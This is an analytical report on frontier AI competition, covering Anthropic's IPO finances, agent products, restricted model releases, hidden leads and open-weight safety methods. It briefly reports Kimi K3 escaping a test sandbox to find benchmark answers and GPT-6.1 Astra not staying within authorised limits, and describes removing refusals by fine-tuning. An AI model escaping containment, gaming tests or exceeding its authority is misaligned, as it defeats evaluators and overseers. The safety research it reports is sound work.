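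## Are the leaders moving to agents and specialised products?

When a follower's model does the same work for less, a leader can still charge more if customers want what it sells along with the model. Customers might want the harness, a connection to their files and software, or engineers to install these. Such products and services are complementary assets in Teece's sense. If the leaders now make their money from them, they should be selling many, and their profits should depend less on having the best model. They have launched the products, but their profits are harder to interpret, even though Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on 19 November 2026.

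### From chatbots to agents

In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent that plans changes to a program, edits the files, runs tests and fixes errors. OpenAI followed with its Codex agent in May and Google with Gemini CLI in June. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files, operates other applications and hides the underlying code. Anthropic claims that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

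Anthropic also sells the components for building agents, and says they are the same ones it uses for its own applications. A software company that builds a coding agent on Claude is therefore both Anthropic's customer and its competitor.

Products for particular fields are mostly the general model with extra connections. Claude for Financial Services, launched in July 2025, links Claude to suppliers of market data, and Claude for Life Sciences, launched that October, links it to laboratory software and research databases. A follower could probably match these products fairly easily, because the data suppliers can sell the same connection to anyone. In cybersecurity, the leaders have gone further and offer some models or abilities only to selected users.

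Many firms also want help with installation. In December 2025 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that Accenture would train about 30,000 staff to work with Claude. OpenAI sends engineers to work at large customers. This service takes a lot of labour, and consultants who can install Claude can also learn to install competing models such as Kimi.

### Who may resell a model

A leader can also decide which other companies may build products on its model. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end access for Cursor, a popular coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX also owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct rival's product. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of another coding tool's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy the tool, Windsurf.

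These decisions suggest that the leaders value the customer relationship more than some of the revenue from selling tokens. But a coding tool that loses one leader's model can switch to another leader's or to an open-weight one, which weakens the threat of cutting it off. Carrying out the threat can also be expensive. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic hasn't named them, so it isn't known whether any compete with its agents.

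Resellers have power over the leaders as well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. About $7.8 billion of its revenue came through the cloud companies. If they received nearly all of those fees, they kept roughly a third of what their customers paid for Claude.

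That is a large share for distribution, which is roughly what Teece's theory would predict. Big firms already buy computing through their accounts with the cloud companies, which also supply Anthropic's chips, hold its shares and sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies could favour their own products, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If profits move from the model to what surrounds it, some will go to them.

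### Where Anthropic's money comes from

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, shows that revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The prospectus is dated 26 October, and the company added third-quarter results a week later. The later figures in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). First-quarter revenue is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue.

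| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | not available | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion |

In the first half of the year, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage-based charges and little came from regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). This doesn't show how much revenue comes from agents, because customers can use tokens through Claude Code or through their own software.

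In February 2026, before the prospectus, Claude Code's sales were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, or about $210 million a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total revenue averaged almost $1.6 billion a month that quarter, so the agent brought in perhaps an eighth of it. That share may well have changed since. Among customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, over half used both the developer platform and one of Anthropic's own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

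Anthropic had more than 11,900 of these large customers on 30 September, up from just over 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them spent at least $10 million each. Office work brings in far less. Employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each user of Claude's enterprise plan who doesn't write code, so a million such users would bring in less than $900 million a year. Cowork may be spreading quickly, but at that price it would need tens of millions of users to match what Anthropic already earns.

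Anthropic earns a high margin. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that it kept 85% of revenue after these costs, up from 12% a year earlier, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Anthropic would struggle to keep margins this high if its products were interchangeable with cheaper ones.

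The margin could come from the products around the model, but there are at least two other explanations. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and a seller that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices. Claude may also have been better than the alternatives for the work customers cared about most.

Anthropic's spending suggests that it is focused on building better models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its compute bill went on training, research and internal use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that expected to make its money from integration and support would probably spend less on the next model. Anthropic's accounts fit at least as well with a different strategy of selling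 each new model at a high margin while it is ahead and spending the proceeds on its successor.

OpenAI has filed for its own share sale only confidentially, so its figures are less reliable. Its finance chief said annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. On 29 September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to an annual rate of $68 billion, which would make the two about the same size, though companies calculate such rates differently.

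### How one side can lead in tokens and the other in revenue

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Open-weight models have a much larger share of the activity there than of the revenue. If x is their share of tokens and a closed model earns k times as much per token, their share of revenue is

x / (x + k(1 − x))

In Mozilla's figures for mid-2025, open-weight models had about 20% of the activity and 4% of the revenue, so k is 6. The table shows what would happen if open-weight models grew more popular and the price ratio stayed the same.

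| Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 86% | 50% |

Open-weight models could therefore handle most of the tokens while closed models kept four-fifths of the money. Some of this may already be happening. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, a company that mainly hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative size, because the OpenAI figure is five months older and excludes ChatGPT. Even so, a single hosting company was operating on the same scale as a leading developer's API.

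Prices differ this much partly because several hosts can sell the same open-weight model and undercut one another, while a closed model's developer sets its price. The host also keeps most of the revenue from an open-weight model. Moonshot receives money only from resellers large enough to need a separate agreement, so even if open-weight models earned a large share of revenue, they might fund little new research at Moonshot.

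Token counts can mislead, especially for agents, because a model that writes twice as much to finish the same task is counted as being used twice as much. OpenRouter's data also leave out large companies that buy directly from a developer or through Amazon, and everyone who runs a model on their own servers. Its figures are a reasonable guide to what programmers choose when switching is easy, but they represent the whole market poorly.

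### Have followers copied the agents?

The followers quickly copied the products. Alibaba released Qwen Code, a coding agent for the command line, in July 2025, five months after the preview of Claude Code. Alibaba adapted it from Gemini CLI, whose code Google had published. Moonshot now sells Kimi Code for programming and Kimi Work for office tasks, with separate agents for slides, spreadsheets and documents. Kimi Work was available by October 2026, nine months after Cowork.

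Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents working at a command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 means very little, because on a test with 100 tasks it would be less than one task, and chance alone could easily shift either score by four or five points. The comparison is also Moonshot's own, and K3.1 Pro was a month newer than Opus 5.5.

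Amazon's tests are more independent, although Amazon competes with Moonshot and has invested heavily in Anthropic. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 in Amazon's software engineering tests but trailed far behind it in scientific research. Moonshot's coding result therefore seems believable. That result doesn't extend to every kind of agent task, even though Moonshot trained the model by reinforcement learning on what it describes as hundreds of domains.

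There is less evidence on very long tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's private test of long programming jobs, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3, which shows progress from one Moonshot model to the next. Moonshot also describes a project in which the model built a simulator of human walking over 167 assignments and 420 reviews. The simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. This is impressive, but companies choose demonstrations that worked. In AISI's hacking tests, an open-weight model lagged further on long network attacks than on short tasks, which suggests that followers may still have more trouble with long tasks.

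An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model, which makes these comparisons hard to read. If each company tests its model in its own harness, the result describes the product that a customer would buy. If all the models run in one shared harness, the result says more about the models themselves. To separate the two effects, a tester would run each model in both its own harness and the shared one:

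- model advantage = leader's model in the shared harness − follower's model in the shared harness
- harness advantage = leader's model in its own harness − leader's model in the shared harness

A shared harness isn't perfectly neutral either, because developers often train a model to use particular tools and it may do worse with others.

Cloutier and colleagues, who found that catch-up times halved from one era to the next, came fairly close to using a shared harness. They ran most of the benchmarks themselves with Prime Intellect's software, for both open-weight and closed models. They took the remaining scores from other testers and matched those testers' settings when combining both sets of scores in one chart. The halving continues into the era of agents, which suggests that followers are improving the models behind their agents, not just the software around them. Cloutier and colleagues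 also consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that drove Anthropic's growth, but write that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, which is surely an exaggeration.

The harness itself doesn't seem to give a leader a lasting advantage. In Mozilla's comparison, a harness built by independent programmers was better than an AI developer's own, at least for a while, and followers can use whatever such programmers publish.

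### Would customers leave?

Customers may stay with a leader's agent even if a follower copies it perfectly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors written before the prospectus, argues that Anthropic's advantage can last. It puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54% and describes it as part of the systems companies use to test, release and approve software, so replacing it takes more than swapping one model for another. On this view, switching costs last, while a benchmark lead loses half its value in 6 to 12 months.

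However, switching is mostly a one-off expense, while a cheaper agent saves money every month. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a leader's agent and could get the same work from a follower's for $400,000. If switching costs $300,000, it pays for itself in six months. If the company's use grew ninefold and the cost of switching tripled, switching would pay for itself in two months. A customer whose spending grows therefore has a stronger reason to look for something cheaper, although investors usually take that growth as a sign of loyalty. Coding agents may also lower the cost of switching, since they are good at rewriting the connections between programs.

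The example assumes that the follower's agent does equally good work. For many large customers, quality probably matters more than price, because an hour of a programmer's time usually costs more than the tokens an agent uses in that hour.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. So far, few seem to have done so. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had earlier. But that figure covers the months when agents first became useful to many companies, and nearly any seller of a good agent would have kept its customers then.

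The third quarter is a better test. According to the analyst Henry Blodget, Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to GPT-6 Astra being impressive. If that is right, integration didn't protect Anthropic from a few months of weaker models.

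Other explanations are possible. Astra reached customers only in September, so it can't account for much of the quarter. Anthropic points to seasonal effects, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Revenue also grew every month, so customers as a group didn't leave despite complaints about the product. This pattern would fit an advantage that helps a leader keep existing customers but doesn't bring in many new ones.

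The advantage could last longer if Anthropic used data from its agents' successes and failures to improve them. But by default its commercial terms don't let it train on business customers' content, which includes much of the most valuable data, and Moonshot collects data from its own agents too. Customers' trust probably matters more than usage data. An American bank may refuse to send its files to Moonshot at any price, although it could still run Kimi's weights on its own servers or use them through an American host.

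Anthropic has begun to share its efficiency gains with customers. It claims that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, and that Anthropic preserved its margins. The lower cost gives customers less reason to switch, but it also means Anthropic must sell far more work to keep growing. Its five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once its partners deliver all the capacity, about one and a half times its current annual revenue. Coding alone may not pay for that, so Anthropic needs agents for other work to bring in much more than $75 a month per user, in fields where followers have had less time to catch up.

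The evidence so far suggests that followers copy agents about as quickly as they copied chatbots, at least in coding, and that leaders keep some customers for longer than their technical lead would justify. PitchBook's case for a lasting advantage would look much stronger if Claude fell clearly behind for two or three quarters and its existing customers kept spending as much.

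## Are the leaders keeping their strongest models out of general release?

Followers copied the leaders' agents within months of seeing them, but they can't copy a model without access to it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited some models, or some abilities of a model, to selected users, and OpenAI cancelled one release. Both companies also used new models in their own research before selling them. Recent release delays seem to have lasted one to four months, which makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

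### Restricted releases

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are larger than its earlier ones, in February 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, it gave access only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*). Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, and that it wanted defenders to fix important programs first.

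thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what people might do with a text generator, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos had found. The restriction didn't hold completely. An unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone as Claude Fable 5.

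OpenAI restricted one ability instead of a whole model. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework, and two days later it began releasing Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Astra is therefore part of the public frontier in programming but not in hacking, and hacking tests of the public version will underestimate what OpenAI's own staff can do with it.

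### A cancelled release and an unreleased mathematician

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan after the model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Reuters' account of the same report adds that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The concern was the model's own behaviour rather than criminal use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the cancellation set the public back by a few weeks at most.

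On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to a particular model. That was probably the model that wrote the manuscripts, or a closely related one. Outsiders can check the results but can't use or copy the model. Followers now know that such results are possible, however, just as they learned from o1 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason.

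### Models that help build their successors

A developer can also benefit from a model by using it internally. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% is work at automation level AL4, in which Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that gave higher ratings could raise the figure without any change in the work.

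The index also measures a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

METR, which spent August to October inside Anthropic, estimated a larger effect. According to Tech Trenches' summary of METR's 5 November report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than to work alone. This is the best outside evidence so far, but Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative.

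The doubling doesn't measure how much a leader gains by keeping a model to itself, because rivals can rent good models too. If the private model makes research 10% faster than the best public model would, four months of exclusive use add about 12 days of extra progress. If it makes research 50% faster, they add two months.

Private models seem to have contributed little to the development of new models in early 2026. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos and attributed its identifiable gains to human research, though it admitted it couldn't publicly substantiate this (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*). By November, Pachocki wrote that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He still attributed the steep improvement in OpenAI's pre-training that year mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI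 Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei says that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, which means getting the model to act as its developers intend. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also quotes a footnote saying that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

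According to the essay, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, and limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Rojas describes the release pause in the past tense, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) treats it as still in force. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so any continuing pause must apply to newer models.

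Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule is meant as a first step against recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without people. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 48 days apart. If it finished a new frontier model that often, a 14-day wait before using each model for capability research would keep the newest one out of that research 29% of the time. With a 60-day wait, researchers would always be at least one model behind, because the next model would be finished before they could use the last one.

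### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor and understand their models better. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the current method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the same loss that Gundlach and colleagues used in their argument about convergence:

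L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. The last column of the table converts L into the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms. OpenAI tested the model on held-out parts of its internal code.

| Model | L | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
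| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, and the range in the last row is his extrapolation, not a limit. Mint's *Explained* reports that he lists several weaknesses himself: developers use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible value, and reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

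OpenAI's history shows how serious that last weakness is. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would hardly have affected OpenAI's move to reasoning models. Perplexity might still be useful alongside tests of what finished models can do. It also has an advantage over public benchmarks, since a developer can report it for a model outsiders have never used.

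### How long is the hidden lead?

The hidden lead is the time between a leader first having a given level of capability and the public getting a model that good. A lag calculated from release dates leaves it out. Followers also work on their models before releasing them, so

actual lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when it went on sale. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for 90 days before release and Moonshot had used K3.1 Pro for 30, the actual lag would have been 112 days.

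A leader can therefore make followers appear to catch up by releasing its models later. Anthropic said in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A follower that fully matched Mythos that month would be about four months behind if we count from its general release in June, six from its announcement in April, and eight from February.

Only a few cases have dates for both the first known use and the general release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says training ended in August 2022. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark, published results for OpenAI's o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first date is when OpenAI publicly discussed the unreleased model's cyber risk. The last row assumes Astra was at least as capable as the cancelled GPT-6.1.

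| Model | First dated use or mention | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Mythos class | February 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 101 to 128 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | at least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | at least 50 days |

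A reasonable estimate is that the leaders have recent models for 1 to 4 months before releasing them. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, that delay amounts to between one and five points. Adding the delay to the 3 to 8 months measured between public releases gives an actual lag of 4 to 12 months, minus any time the followers hold their own models before release. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months for Chinese developers is consistent with this.

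The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI spent part of the seven months for GPT-4 turning a text predictor into a usable product, and it changed o3 between the December test and the release. Companies are also more likely to talk about unusually long delays. But models that never reach the public have no release date, so the table leaves out the cases where the hidden lead might be longest.

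OpenAI's perplexity graph shows a gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model, which confirms that OpenAI had a hidden lead in November. The graph doesn't show how many months of progress the gap represents.

### Reasons for holding a model back

A developer can have several reasons for holding a model back, and it may not state all of them. Each reason would lead it to behave somewhat differently.

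| Main motive | What the developer would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Withhold the dangerous abilities and release them when safeguards are ready |
| Protect the weights | Limit its own staff's access too, and delay training if security is weak |
| Save scarce compute | Release the model when new servers arrive, or charge enough to limit demand |
| Keep a research advantage | Use the model heavily in its own research while outsiders wait |
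| Prevent distillation | Sell access only to verified customers, whatever their field |

Concern about misuse best explains the restrictions on Mythos and Astra. Anthropic chose partners for Mythos who could repair software, and OpenAI withheld only Astra's hacking abilities. Preventing distillation was probably not the main aim, because Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, when Chinese developers were already collecting Claude's output on a large scale. Keeping Mythos from the public may still have made it harder to distil.

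Compute is harder to rule out as a reason for limiting access to Mythos. According to *ai 162 visions of mythos*, the model was so expensive to run that cost may have held back its release, though Anthropic could have charged more. Anthropic has said that demand exceeds its capacity. If it published the dates when it finished the safeguards and brought new servers online, outsiders could see whether the June release followed the safeguards or the servers.

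The training delay seems to fit Anthropic's stated concern for security better than an attempt to keep a research advantage, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't help with research. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company's prospectus had already given protection against theft as the reason for the delay and warned that such pauses could leave it behind competitors. A research advantage seems most plausible as the motive for holding back the unreleased mathematics model, but OpenAI may just not have finished turning it into a product. Records of how much of OpenAI's research used the model would help settle this.

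### Are the delays self-serving?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay. Only Anthropic knows when pre-training was supposed to start, and only Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait either, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Tech Trenches also notes that the company's warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a financing event. The November essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares.

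The point about verification is strong, but the timing shows very little. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and listed on 19 November, so every day from 16 October to 29 November was within ten days of one of these events. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but that doesn't settle the matter either, because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes and index funds had to buy it that day. The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement there would expose Anthropic to legal action.

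Other critics object to the rules Amodei wants. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told the essay's readers that rules for frontier developers would let companies with many lawyers write the law and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulators. A company that has just raised $81 billion would find it easier to bear a waiting period. But the proposed law would apply only at or near the frontier, so most followers would be exempt until they had nearly caught up.

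Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI accuses Anthropic of racing to superintelligence while it talks about restraint. His examples include the company's enormous orders for computing power, its secret chip team and Claude's growing role in research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Anthropic gives his accusation some support in its prospectus, where it says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

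Amodei replied to Calvin on 21 October with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. He wrote that holding back Mythos had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He thinks Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. In his November essay, he also grants that self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be trusted as a complete solution, and argues from this for legislation.

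This answer explains why a company that worries about AI might still build it quickly, but not whether a particular delay was necessary. OpenAI's published perplexity figures are more useful for judging that, because they informed competitors of its progress and gave outsiders a baseline for later releases. Microsoft then published its own model's figure on the same test. thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, though securities rules may prevent Anthropic from doing so before its quiet period ends on 14 December.

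## What happens to the risks when a capability reaches open weights?

OpenAI can make the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced hacking requests, but nobody can enforce that refusal once a follower publishes weights with the same ability. The public then depends on what the developer removed from the model before release and what defenders repaired in the meantime.

### What a developer gives up

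A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor requests, ban a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped an isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next models not to do this, but it can't correct the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

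Some control passes to the companies that host open-weight models. A host can filter requests and close accounts, but a customer it turns away can look for a less strict host. A criminal group or a government with its own servers can run the model without a host.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released. But anyone able to train the model further can remove the refusals. Refusal training seems to change the model's behaviour only superficially, leaving the underlying abilities in place. Companies can even weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on harmless text.

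### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could use this as a safeguard by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small language model to identify and keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

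O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering with public multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that test. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

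The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. This is still a small amount of training, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Good text may be harder to get than computing power, because the dataset that supplied it cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

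Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The model could use the abstract, as an agent with a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The models were far smaller and weaker than current ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on frontier models.

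OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It had halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. The two findings are compatible because halving a dataset probably leaves at least one copy of most facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every copy.

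Filtering may also work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not from picking up general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking probably falls in between, because it takes specialised knowledge but also ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove from a coding model.

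### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot tried filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the model, and compared the result with a similar version trained with that material left in. Constantin reports the scores, which come from Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The last column gives the number of successes per failure.

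| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unrestricted | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The released model fails twice as often as the unrestricted one, so the filtering had a real effect. But the score would have risen by 57 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro without filtering, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that increase. Most of the hacking ability seems to have come with the general improvement in coding.

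The comparison doesn't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. That may be easier with K3.1 Pro than with the models in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training the existing K3 further. Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability midway through training and in reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pre-training is probably still there. Nobody has independently verified the scores, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

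Zhipu (Z.ai) took nearly the opposite approach with GLM-5.3. It deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, then delayed publishing the weights because of the risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders more time but did not change the weights. Managing the risks of open-weight models still involves unsolved technical problems (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

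### Testing the worst case before release

Users can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the published version may underestimate the danger. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to release it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could retrain the model but not build one like it. They removed the model's refusals, with little or no loss of general ability, and used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills.

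The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

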